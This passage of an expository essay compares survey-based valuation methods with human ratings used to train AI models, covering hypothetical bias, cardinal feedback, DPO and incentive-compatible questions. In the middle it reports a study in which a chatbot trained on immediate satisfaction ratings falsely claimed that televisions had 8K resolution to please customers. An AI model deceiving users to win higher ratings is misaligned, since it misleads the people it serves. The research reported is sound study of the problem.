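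List and Gallet, Murphy and colleagues, and Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, all report less hypothetical bias for private goods than for public ones. Penn and Hu's analysis is the broadest of these, with 131 studies. But Foster and Burrows (2017) found more bias for private goods, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference, with medians of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Even in the regressions of Murphy and colleagues, whether private goods show less bias depends on which other variables are included. An answer on a rater's screen looks more like a private good than a fleet of escort ships does, but the evidence is too mixed to justify expecting better ratings for that reason.

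The evidence on question format is also of limited use for understanding ratings. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, possibly because a choice puts the alternatives in front of them. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments. For consumer goods, however, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from other judgments such as choices between products, overstate real values more than direct questions do. Nearly all of these studies include a price somewhere in the question, and none tests what happens when people compare two things that cost nothing.

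### What takes the place of hypothetical bias in ratings?

Without payments, ratings can't have hypothetical bias in the strict sense, and a uniform inflation of values would do them little harm.

But hypothetical bias seems to grow with the amount people state, which is the main conclusion of Murphy and colleagues. They predict almost no overstatement at $10, but stated values 1.5 times the real payment at $21.50 and twice the real payment at $32.50. The real payments would be about $10, $14.30 and $16.25. The order stays the same, but the $22.50 difference between the lowest and highest stated values corresponds to a real difference of only about $6.25.

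These figures are rough. A simpler version of the same regression gives a ratio of 1.84 at $7.18. The pattern also comes from comparing different experiments, not the same person's answers about cheap and expensive things, and experiments whose participants overstate most will tend to report the largest stated values because of the overstatement itself. Even if the pattern is real, it would have little effect on a simple choice between two answers, because stretching the scale doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

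The protection disappears if researchers ask raters for amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum did so in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, where five raters stated what they would pay to replace one answer with another in more than 25,000 cases. The raters had an imaginary budget to spread over all the prompts, and nobody collected any money. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes inflation that multiplies all of one rater's amounts equally, but not inflation that is proportionally greater for larger amounts. Their method relies on $5 being worth exactly five times as much as $1, but on the figures above, people who state $32.50 would pay only about 1.6 times as much as people who state $10, rather than 3.25 times.

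Whitfill and Slocum cite Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis among the evidence that willingness-to-pay questions are robust. The average bias it found is modest, but the bias is larger for more valuable products. In defence of the method, a better answer to a single question is probably worth a small sum, and Murphy and colleagues found the least overstatement for small sums.

A more serious relative of hypothetical bias needs no prices. Survey respondents state a value before they have paid for anything or received it. Raters usually judge advice before anyone has followed it, so they have to guess how it will turn out. If an answer can make the outcome look better than it will be, the values that raters act on differ by

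(*r*_A − *r*_B) + (*o*_A − *o*_B)

where *r* is an answer's true value and *o* is the false optimism it creates. The second term is an error tied to a feature of the answer, so it doesn't cancel, and training can exploit it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop. A chatbot advises a customer on three products, such as televisions. It has a table of their features, which the customer can learn about only by asking. The customer then buys one product or none, and rates the chatbot. Liang and colleagues scored the purchase separately. Buying nothing earned 0, buying a product without the required feature earned −1, and buying a suitable product earned up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

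When the ratings came straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot said two of the products had it, though neither did. The researchers then trained another chatbot on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. Its purchase scores rose during training and ended above zero. It truthfully told the customer that no television on offer had 8K.

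The outcomes the raters saw were simulated too, but they didn't have to be perfectly accurate to help. The simulation doesn't include the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't earn a higher rating by making the outcome look better.

An AI model played both the customer and the rater during training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far human raters are misled. In a separate online study with people, though, the chatbots trained with hindsight led to better purchases and higher satisfaction. The result also depends on customers having no other way to check a claim. When a rater chooses between two goldfish poems, there is no later outcome to predict wrongly.

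In one respect, ratings are closer to behaviour than surveys are. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses the PRISM data set, in which 1,396 people first scored the importance of seven qualities in AI responses from 0 to 100, and later rated actual responses. When they had nothing to give up, they scored most of the qualities as important. Five of the seven averaged above 75, with helpfulness at 89.6 and factual accuracy at 88.7. But when the same people rated several responses to the same prompt, they distinguished sharply between them, typically putting 52 points between the best and the worst. Length, formatting and other features they hadn't been asked about were at least as strongly associated with these ratings as the text features meant to represent the seven qualities.

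The gap between saying and doing thus lies between people's general statements and their ratings, which count as doing. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many ratings express a genuine preference, grant that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. A developer who trained a model on lists of stated priorities would have more reason to worry about hypothetical bias than one who trains it on choices. But choosing a response is different from relying on it, and the shoppers ran into trouble when they relied on one.

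### Does it matter that raters have no budget?

Respondents to a valuation survey should remember that money they spend on seabirds can't go on rent, and the NOAA panel wanted interviewers to remind them. Raters of AI outputs have no such budget to consider. One could therefore argue that ratings are worse than surveys because raters may be more careless about value, or that ratings are better because they may avoid errors about affordability.

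Both arguments assume that people's budgets affect their survey answers a lot. *Do Reminders of Substitutes and Budget Constraints Influence Contingent Valuation Estimates?* (Loomis, Gonzalez-Caban and Gregory, 1994) tested the panel's advice with two mail surveys about protecting old-growth forests in Oregon from fire. The surveys were the same except that one reminded people of their budgets and of other things they might want to protect. The mean values were identical, and the curves relating price to votes didn't differ significantly.

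An earlier review, *Valuing Environmental Goods* by Cummings, Brookshire and colleagues, which the US Environmental Protection Agency funded in the 1980s, similarly reports that giving people explicit budget information generally made no statistical difference to their bids. Some of the studies it covered went beyond reminding respondents of their budgets and asked which other spending they would cut.

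A reminder about budgets can change an answer only if respondents had forgotten their budgets and are willing to act on the reminder. The null results therefore have two possible explanations. Respondents may already have had their budgets in mind. Support for the escort ships fell steadily as the tax rose, which shows that they paid some attention to cost. Or they may have read the reminder, agreed with it, and answered as before because they wouldn't have to pay. The experiments on hypothetical bias support the second explanation at least in part, since people do pay less when the money is real. Under either explanation, reminding respondents of their budgets doesn't make those budgets binding.

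Neill (1995), in *The Context for substitutes in CVM studies*, found that reminding people of other environmental goods did not change their values for a particular good, but having them value several goods at the same time did. Cummings and colleagues also report lower bids when researchers described the possible substitutes in more detail.

Pairwise ratings have an advantage here, because the rater always sees the alternative and has to pass over answer B to favour answer A. But the rater doesn't judge whether the improvement is worth more than an improvement to some other answer, or worth what it costs to produce.

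A longer answer takes more time to read, and a user in a hurry may mind that more than a paid rater does. In the PRISM data, people whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Raters therefore seem to apply their own limits on attention, but these may differ from the limits of the people who later use the model, which is a problem for developers.

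The larger monetary difference between valuation surveys and ratings of AI outputs is that only survey respondents face a price. Even an imaginary price makes people say whether a good is worth having at that cost. The missing budget is a smaller difference, because neither group has to live within one while answering.

### Taxes, fees and protest answers

Economists first called payment vehicle effects "vehicle bias" because they assumed that some ways of paying reveal the true value and others distort it.

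Among the early studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, some found strong effects of the payment vehicle, one found none, and a pair by the same team found both. One study of several biases estimated that bids were distorted by up to 40 percent.

At a 1984 conference in Palo Alto, Kenneth Arrow and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the idea of vehicle bias. They argued that a cleaner river funded by a general tax and one funded by anglers' permits are different goods, because people can reasonably care who pays and whether the arrangement is fair. If people value the two differently, neither value is wrong, and the search for an unbiased vehicle is misguided. Cummings and colleagues had used the term themselves but came to agree. They concluded that a survey should name the vehicle the government would most likely use, and that analysts should apply the result only to that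 arrangement.

The argument is persuasive when people have views about taxes and fairness, but less so when they only notice a gate fee more than a small rise in a water bill. A researcher who sees two different averages can't easily tell which of these caused the difference.

Rating tasks have no payment vehicle, so they have no vehicle effects. But if Arrow and Kahneman are right, those effects were partly information about what people value, and AI ratings can miss similar information. People may care about how an answer reaches them as well as what it says. A blunt reply about a medical symptom might be welcome in a tool for doctors but not in an app for teenagers. A rater who sees only the prompt and two texts has to imagine the setting or ignore it. The reward model then applies the resulting scores in every setting where developers use it, which is the kind of transfer that Cummings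 and colleagues warned against.

Anchoring on a price also disappears, because raters aren't given an opening figure. But Kahneman took anchoring on the interviewer's first price as a sign that people knew too little about the good to put a value on it. If he was right, removing the figure doesn't remove the underlying uncertainty, and raters who are just as unsure about two answers will choose between them on some other basis.

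Protest answers seem the easiest failure to rule out. Suppose that 80 households out of 100 would pay $50 each for a cleaner river, and that the other 20 value it just as highly but answer zero because they think the polluter should pay. Counting the zeros gives an average of $40, and dropping them gives $50. But if the protesters valued it less, dropping them would make the average too high. Either way, views about who should pay affect an estimate that is supposed to measure the value of a cleaner river.

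Some people object to monetary valuation surveys because they think the polluter should pay. Raters of AI outputs don't have this reason to object, since nobody asks them to pay, but they can still object to the question, for instance when both answers are offensive or when the prompt asks for a judgment they don't think anyone should make. If the interface doesn't let them decline, their objection is recorded as a choice like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which a routine greeting gives raters nothing to have a preference about but they must still rate it. They also point out that answers to opinion surveys shift dramatically when people are allowed to say "don't know".

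People do skip questions when they are allowed to. In the PRISM study, participants explaining their choice after an ordinary conversation could mark a quality as not applicable. They did so 21 percent of the time for whether a response reflected their values, and 19 percent of the time for diversity. These weren't protests, since a question about values may not fit a request for a recipe. If the researchers had required an answer, these would have been more or less arbitrary.

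Forced choices of this kind do limited damage if they are close to random, but skipped choices can do more if developers drop them. If raters who decline to judge political answers have different views from those who judge them, the remaining data will over-represent the views of the raters who didn't decline, much as a survey average is skewed when the analyst discards people who protested.

### Buying prices and selling prices

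Willingness to accept is often much higher than willingness to pay. In the roughly 200 studies that Horowitz and McConnell reviewed in 2002, the mean ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was about 7. The median was just over 2.5, according to *gain and loss domains and the choice of welfare measure*. As with hypothetical bias, a few very large ratios raise the mean.

Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirm that the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public and other non-market goods. It is also smaller when people have experience with the good, from real markets or repeated rounds of an experiment, and when the procedure rewards truthful answers. But hypothetical questions and weak methods don't account for the whole gap.

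Economic theory can explain part of the gap between buying and selling prices. The two should be similar for a good with a close substitute, because people need little compensation for losing it. An unspoilt coast has no close substitute, and there may be no sum large enough to make up for losing it. Psychologists add that people feel the loss of something they own more strongly than an equal gain.

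A third explanation is that many experiments confuse their participants. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Plott and Zeiler carefully trained people in the procedure before trading coffee mugs with them. The gap was no longer statistically different from zero, though later researchers using similar procedures with other goods and participants did not always get the same result.

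Vossler and colleagues applied the idea to public goods in a survey on protecting wetlands in northern Quebec. One group voted on paying for protection, and another voted on accepting compensation. Among respondents who saw at least a moderate chance that the survey would influence the government, the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was between 1.0 and 1.2. When the researchers left these beliefs out of the analysis, the estimates of willingness to accept became implausibly large and very imprecise.

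Earlier studies give some reason to take this seriously. Vossler and colleagues found that 91 percent of the 45 previous surveys comparing the two measures had relied entirely on formats other than a single yes-or-no vote. Nearly three quarters had used only payments that people could avoid, such as donations. The result still needs some caution because the study did not randomly assign respondents' beliefs, and people who trust a government to act on a survey may differ in other ways from people who don't.

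For a rater, the choice between a buying price and a selling price doesn't arise. Carson explains that the right measure depends on who has the property right: people who already own a good should say what they would accept for it, and people who don't should say what they would pay. A rater owns neither of the two answers. If owning an answer adds a bonus *d* to its value, the gap the rater acts on is

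(*r*_A − *r*_B) + *d*(own_A − own_B)

where "own" is 1 for an answer that belongs to the rater and 0 for one that doesn't. With two unowned texts, the second term is zero. Two answers to the same prompt are also close substitutes, so even the part of the gap that standard theory explains should be small.

Ownership could matter again if the rater helped write one of the texts. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews experiments on how far people feel that a text written with AI is theirs. People felt little ownership when the AI wrote a whole message. They felt more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them automatically, and long suggestions reduced the feeling more than short ones. These experiments measured feelings of ownership, not prices or choices between texts, so they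 don't show that *d* is large. They do suggest looking for it in raters who have edited one of the two answers they compare, rather than in raters who have only read both.

Asking raters for monetary amounts could also bring the gap back without any editing. Whitfill and Slocum ask what a rater would pay to move from one response to another, which treats the first response as the one the rater already has. They could instead have asked how much compensation the rater would want to move the other way. If people treat even an imaginary starting point as their own, the second question would produce larger amounts for the same pair of answers. A plain choice between A and B has no starting point, so its wording can't change which response the rater starts with.

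## What is lost when ratings carry no price?

Leaving money out of a rating task prevents several survey failures, but it also removes information. Suppose a household would pay $60 for escort ships and $6 for a new picnic shelter. The two goods are very different, but the amounts show that the household values the ships about ten times as much. Even if it exaggerates both amounts by half, the ratio is still ten to one. With a price, the household also has to give something up, at least on paper, because money spent on the ships can't be spent on the shelter.

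A pairwise comparison does neither of these things. If a rater prefers one answer because it avoids a spelling mistake, and another because it avoids a dangerous medical error, the data set records one win for each. Counting them equally is harmless as long as training can deliver both improvements, but it matters when training makes some answers better at the expense of others.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in an ordinary run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. They tracked how well the model fitted 100 comparisons it hadn't trained on. The average fit improved, but on 27 percent of the prompts it ended up worse than at the start. Some of those prompts may have had mistaken labels, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often training worsens the fit on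 one prompt while improving it on another. When that happens, the data contains no information about which prompt matters more.

### Why comparisons can't always find the best model

Economists call feedback ordinal if it records only which option is better, and cardinal if it also records by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that a training method that uses only ordinal comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't always find the model a developer would like best, however many comparisons it has.

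The theorem assumes that the developer has a consistent ranking of whole models. The developer can compare any two models, doesn't rank them in circles, and satisfies two more technical conditions from the theory of expected utility. The value of a model π is then a sum over prompts:

*U*(π) = Σ_*x* Σ_*y* π(*y*|*x*) · *r*(*x*,*y*)

As before, π(*y*|*x*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is that answer's value. Two sets of values produce the same ranking of models exactly when

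*r*₁(*x*,*y*) = *a* · *r*₂(*x*,*y*) + *b*(*x*), with *a* > 0

The amount *b* can differ from prompt to prompt, so generous marking on one prompt does no harm. But the multiplier *a* must be the same for every prompt. If a developer doubled the values on medical prompts only, the better answer to each prompt would stay the same, but the best model overall might change.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers Model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers Model 2. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they would produce identical comparison data. A training method must then choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

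Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model A removes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three prompts, but Model A is far better because Model B's improvements are worth only 0.4 in total.

The theorem leaves out the noise in people's choices, which under the Bradley-Terry model carries some information about how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real data sets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers. A reward model can still learn choice frequencies by pooling similar comparisons, but pooling doesn't help if nearly everyone rejects both the spelling slip and the medical error.

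The theorem also covers only comparisons within a prompt. A developer could instead ask whether a rater would rather have the medical error removed or both style improvements made. This question is still ordinal because the rater names no amount, but the answer shows which option matters more to the rater. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking preferences by strength is enough to determine the underlying values, apart from their zero point and unit. So raters don't have to state numbers, but some of their judgments must compare improvements across different prompts.

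Comparing whole answers to different prompts is a less suitable way to make that connection. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for such comparisons. In its simulations, which used a reward model as the rater, they led to better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. But a human rater might have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof, and that judgment depends on *b*(*x*), the part of the value that makes no difference to which model is best. When raters compare two improvements instead, *b*(*x*) cancels out of each.

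### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters to pick the better answer in each pair and enter the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. The raters were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of such work, and earned about $15 an hour. They reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only picking the better answer.

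The amounts look sensible in the examples Whitfill and Slocum give. In a pair valued at 6.34, the prompt was about common data structures and the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum then adapted DPO to use the amounts. Ordinary DPO trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one, while the cardinal version adjusts the model until the gap between the two answers matches the amount the rater stated. On pairs held back from training, the cardinal version's squared error in predicting these amounts was 55.92 percent lower than that of ordinary DPO.

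This result shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn. But the test favours the cardinal method, which was trained on such amounts, while ordinary DPO was not. It also measures how well a model predicts the amounts raters write down, which may differ from what the answers are worth. If raters consistently overvalue confident prose, a model that learns to do the same will score well.

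A small experiment comes closer to the theorem. Raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts, giving both a choice and an amount for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 such cases, the cardinal method selected the preferred model 90 percent of the time and ordinary DPO 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the cardinal method was right 92 percent of the time and ordinary DPO 33 percent. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the difference may be somewhat overstated. Since ordinary DPO was usually right, counting wins may often be good enough when there are few prompts.

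They also ran a full-scale simulation in which a reward model supplied the exact value of every answer. The cardinal method achieved a 50 percent larger gain in average value than ordinary DPO. Human amounts are much noisier, and with the real ratings the advantage was smaller:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as the rater ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
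| The same, weighted by stated willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version ranked about as many pairs correctly, but the pairs it got right mattered more. It did better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if it used the amounts to set priorities. But most of these figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a weaker penalty, the two methods ranked 65 and 50 percent of pairs correctly, and with a stronger one both ranked only 34 percent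 correctly. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the cardinal version did better on the weighted measures at all three penalty settings.

### Do the survey problems come back?

Nobody collected the money that raters said they would spend, so the problems of stated values may return. Dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do to put everyone on one scale, corrects only one kind of error:

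| Error in the stated amounts | What a rater writes for improvements worth $1 and $10 | Does dividing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying every amount by the same factor | $3 and $30 | Yes |
| Adding the same sum to every amount | $2 and $11 | No |
| Overstating large amounts more than small ones | $1 and $20 | No |
| Responding too little to size | $1 and $3 | No |
| Paying extra for a feature such as length | $1 and $12, if the second answer is longer | No |

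Anchoring could fall into the first row if the first amount a rater writes sets the scale for all later ones. But it could affect only the next few amounts, and then dividing wouldn't help.

The error in the second row doesn't affect plain comparisons, because adding $1 to the value of both answers leaves the difference between them unchanged. But when a rater states the value of an improvement directly, an extra $1 overstates that difference by $1. For example, if raters feel silly entering less than a dollar, they would enter $1 for a style improvement worth 20 cents. A hundred such improvements would then add up to $100 rather than $20, as much as the medical error in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

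Dividing each rater's values by their standard deviation can also create differences between raters who agree about most things. Suppose two raters each see 99 minor improvements and one serious error. Both enter 20 cents for every minor improvement, but for the serious error one enters $100 and the other enters $10 because they can't imagine paying more. Their standard deviations are about 10 and 1. After the division, the serious error counts as about 10 for both raters, but a minor improvement counts as 0.02 for the first and 0.2 for the second, a tenfold difference on items they had valued equally.

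Each training pair went to only one of the five raters, so if a rater enters a large amount, nobody can tell whether the improvement was important or the rater was unusual. On a small separate set that several raters judged, their agreement was about 67 percent. If that figure refers to which answer they preferred, and their mistakes were independent, each rater would have picked the better answer about 79 percent of the time.

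Five raters may be enough for Whitfill and Slocum's aim, which is to capture one set of priorities, the developer's own, because a developer could train five people to apply them. But five people are too few to show how much millions of users would value an improvement, and dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

The raters also most likely worked without a budget, even an imaginary one. The caption of the paper's opening figure describes amounts drawn from a fixed total for all prompts, but the account of the raters' instructions mentions no total, and the conclusion lists a fixed budget as an idea for future work. The raters put different kinds of improvement on one scale, but nothing forced them to spend less on one improvement after spending more on another. Some of the amounts weren't in money, since Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting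 a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it. This resembles the NOAA panel's idea of comparing new oil spills with a standard one.

### Scales of strength

Many developers already collect something between a plain choice and a price by asking whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than another. In the example with the medical error, scoring these labels as 1, 2 and 3 would choose the right model. Model A would earn 3 points for the medical correction, and Model B would earn 1 point for each of its two style improvements. But with four style improvements, Model B would win by 4 points to 3, even though its improvements would be worth 0.8 in total and Model A's correction would be worth 100. A scale with a top category can't record that one improvement is worth hundreds of others.

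*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such labels help. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and separately marked each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers trained reward models on the different kinds of rating and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to give the better of two answers the higher score. Training on plain comparisons gave 91.5 percent accuracy. Giving stronger preferences up to three times the weight raised this to 92.7 percent. The separate helpfulness marks did about as well, at 93.0 percent, and a model that used both reached 93.7 percent.

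The raters often disagreed about strength. Their raw labels scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get cleaner data, the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Much of that increase comes from discarding labels that disagreed.

Kaufmann and colleagues found even less benefit from asking raters how strong their preferences were. In their data set, four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Adding these marks improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters to indicate strength improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Response times, which psychologists often find are shorter for strong preferences, did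 poorly, perhaps because raters also had to write explanations. But agreement doesn't measure importance, because all four raters would probably reject the spelling slip.

A more careful statistical treatment can get more out of the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates cut-off points from the data instead of assuming that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If the gap between two responses' scores falls between two cut-offs, the model predicts the corresponding label. In one comparison on RewardBench, this method made 282 errors, while a plain Bradley-Terry reward model made 433. The average score gap in those errors was 0.5 for this method and 3.8 for the plain model, although some of that difference may only mean that the new method's scores lie closer together.

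The cut-offs also offer some protection against raters who use the scale differently. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level, accuracy hardly changed, even when they moved every label. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random made little difference either. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that, in principle, finer labels help a reward model learn if they are right on average, which they are not when raters share an error.

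Finer numerical scales don't solve the problem either. People in the PRISM study rated responses from 1 to 100. If they stretched the scale to fit whatever responses they saw, the typical gap of 52 points could separate two greetings as easily as two pieces of medical advice.

RewardBench counts every pair once, so it can't measure how well any of these methods replace a price. A reward model that ranks the pair with the spelling slip correctly and the pair with the medical error incorrectly scores the same as one that does the opposite. Better accuracy shows that information about the strength of preferences helps a model predict which answer is better, but not that the model has learned which improvements matter most.

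### Points and lotteries

Giving raters a fixed number of points to divide among improvements would force the trade-off that plain scales leave out. A rater with 100 points for 20 improvements might give 80 to correcting a medical error, leaving only 20 for the other 19. But the rater would also have to assign 100 points in a set with no serious errors, where fixing a comma might get 5. Points from different sets therefore wouldn't be comparable unless developers repeated some improvements across sets.

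Lotteries can measure strength of preference without money. A developer could ask a rater to choose between a guaranteed style improvement and a small chance of the medical correction. If the style improvement is worth 0.2 and the correction is worth 100, the rater should be indifferent when the chance is 1 in 500, because 100/500 = 0.2. Lotteries also suit the theory behind Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, which treats a model as a set of probabilities over answers.

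Economists more often use such questions to study attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a standard format, the multiple price list. On each line, people choose between a safer and a riskier bet, and the riskier bet becomes more attractive from one line to the next. The line where someone switches shows how much expected value they would give up for more certainty. A rater's answers would therefore reflect both the value of the improvement and a dislike of risk, and developers would have to separate the two. Whitfill and Slocum leave lotteries, like fixed budgets, to future work.

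### How much value do comparisons lose when people disagree?

A common scale would also help when different people want different answers to the same prompt. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same consistency *c*. If each person supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio of best achievable to actual average value below

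(*c*/2) · (1 + e^(−*c*)) / (1 − e^(−*c*))

The ratio is 1.08 when *c* is 1, 2.5 when *c* is 5, and 5 when *c* is 10. At a ratio of 2.5, users get 40 percent of the average value they could have had.

More consistent choices make the worst case worse. When choices are noisy, people with a slight preference for A pick it only a little more than half the time, while people with a strong preference pick it more often, so the pooled choices contain some information about how strong preferences are. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that this information disappears when everyone always picks their favourite. Careful raters therefore show more reliably which answer they prefer, but their choices reveal less about how much it matters to them.

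In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential worst-case loss of RLHF to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference model writes. In the version of RLHF they analyse, which limits extreme scores, the loss grows only in proportion to *c* when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. This is the best possible result up to a constant factor. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own answers, without asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

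Losses in an actual population may be far below the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used the remaining ratings to measure the value each method achieved. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for answers no alternative would beat on average, had a ratio of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their own method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among an AI model's possible answers, but the result suggests developers can recover some of the lost value by using what they know about their users.

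### Longer answers cost the rater nothing

A price also limits how much of a good people ask for. Support for the escort ships fell as the tax rose, and a larger fleet would have needed a higher tax. A longer AI response takes more time to read, but raters don't have to give anything up to rate it higher.

Suppose an answer of *L* hundred words is worth 10*L* − *L*² to a reader, before counting the time it takes to read. Its value peaks at 500 words. If the time and attention spent reading each hundred words are worth 4 units to the reader, the best length is 300 words. A rater who ignores that time and attention will prefer the 500-word answer, and training will move the model towards it, even if the rater judges the content perfectly.

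Raters have usually read both answers by the time they choose, so choosing the shorter one doesn't save them any time. Raters paid by the hour, as in Whitfill and Slocum's study, don't lose money by reading slowly either. But a user who receives long answers every day spends extra time reading each one.

The claim that the missing price makes answers longer is an inference from how prices work, not an experimental finding. Whitfill and Slocum note that common preference measures reward length, but they didn't test whether a charge for length would change this. Their own question wouldn't impose one, because raters would say what a better answer is worth and decide for themselves whether to count reading time. Raters may also dislike long answers, which would limit length somewhat even without a price. A direct test would charge some raters a small part of their pay for each extra hundred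 words in the answer they choose, and compare their choices with those of raters who pay nothing. Developers can instead subtract points for length, but then they have to decide what a reader's time is worth.

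## Is a public good at stake, and does a rater gain by answering truthfully?

A household that wants escort ships in Prince William Sound could answer a survey truthfully, exaggerate how much it cares, or hide its interest and let others pay. Its best choice depends on what it expects the government to do with the results. Raters of AI outputs don't face a tax, but their choices also shape something many other people will use, so the economic theory of truthful answers may apply to them too.

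### When an answer can affect a decision

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, restate a theory they first published in 2007. It divides survey questions by consequentiality, which is a respondent's belief that the answer may affect a decision and what they will have to pay. A question is inconsequential if the answer can't influence any decision, or if the respondent doesn't care how the decision turns out. Every answer then leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give. They may tell the truth out of habit or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. In some experiments, they may name a high price hoping to be invited to a later round with real money.

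Respondents who think their answers may influence policy have a reason to choose them carefully, as voters do, but the answer that serves them best may be untrue. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would donate to a new nature reserve. Someone who wants the reserve does best to say yes, because a strong response makes the project more likely, and then free-ride by leaving the donating to others. Carson and Groves therefore expect surveys about donations to overstate what people will give, and real donations to understate what the reserve is worth to them. A compulsory tax prevents this strategy, because people who say yes will have to pay if the project goes ahead.

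Carson relies on this theory to defend good surveys against the experiments on hypothetical bias. As better evidence, Carson and Groves point to a water supply project in Rhode Island. In a survey that fed into the policy process, 48 percent of respondents supported the project at a cost of $250, and 46 percent voted for it in the binding referendum that followed. The match is impressive, but people were voting on a local service they knew they might soon have to pay for, which is an easier case than a remote coast.

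### Why a single yes-or-no vote encourages the truth

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) prove part of this theory in *Truth in Consequentiality*. They show that a single yes-or-no vote gives nobody a reason to lie if respondents care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay, the vote concerns only one project, and a yes vote sometimes makes that project more likely and never less likely.

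Let *U*₁ be a respondent's well-being with the project, after paying for it, and *U*₀ their well-being without it. Voting yes instead of no changes their expected well-being by

[P(project | yes) − P(project | no)] · (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

The first bracket is never negative. The second is positive if the respondent prefers the project, so a yes can only help them, and negative if they prefer to keep their money, so a yes can only hurt them. This holds however other people vote and however little influence the respondent has, as long as they have some. If they are sure their vote can't matter, the first bracket is zero and they have no incentive either way.

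Other formats lack this property. Suppose a respondent likes programme C best, the status quo A second and programme B least. If C seems to have little support, they may do better to choose A, because a vote for C could let B win. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, explain that when questions are open-ended, people who favour a programme may overstate their value if they think the total will decide whether it goes ahead, or understate it if they think the answers will determine their own bill.

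Vossler and colleagues show that answering truthfully remains the best strategy in a series of yes-or-no votes if three further conditions hold: the government can adopt at most one project, each vote affects only the project it is about, and each project matches a possible policy exactly. Respondents can rarely be sure that these conditions hold. If they expect officials to combine all the answers into one programme, they might try to keep the final price down by rejecting an expensive project they would accept on its own.

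### A field test in Quebec

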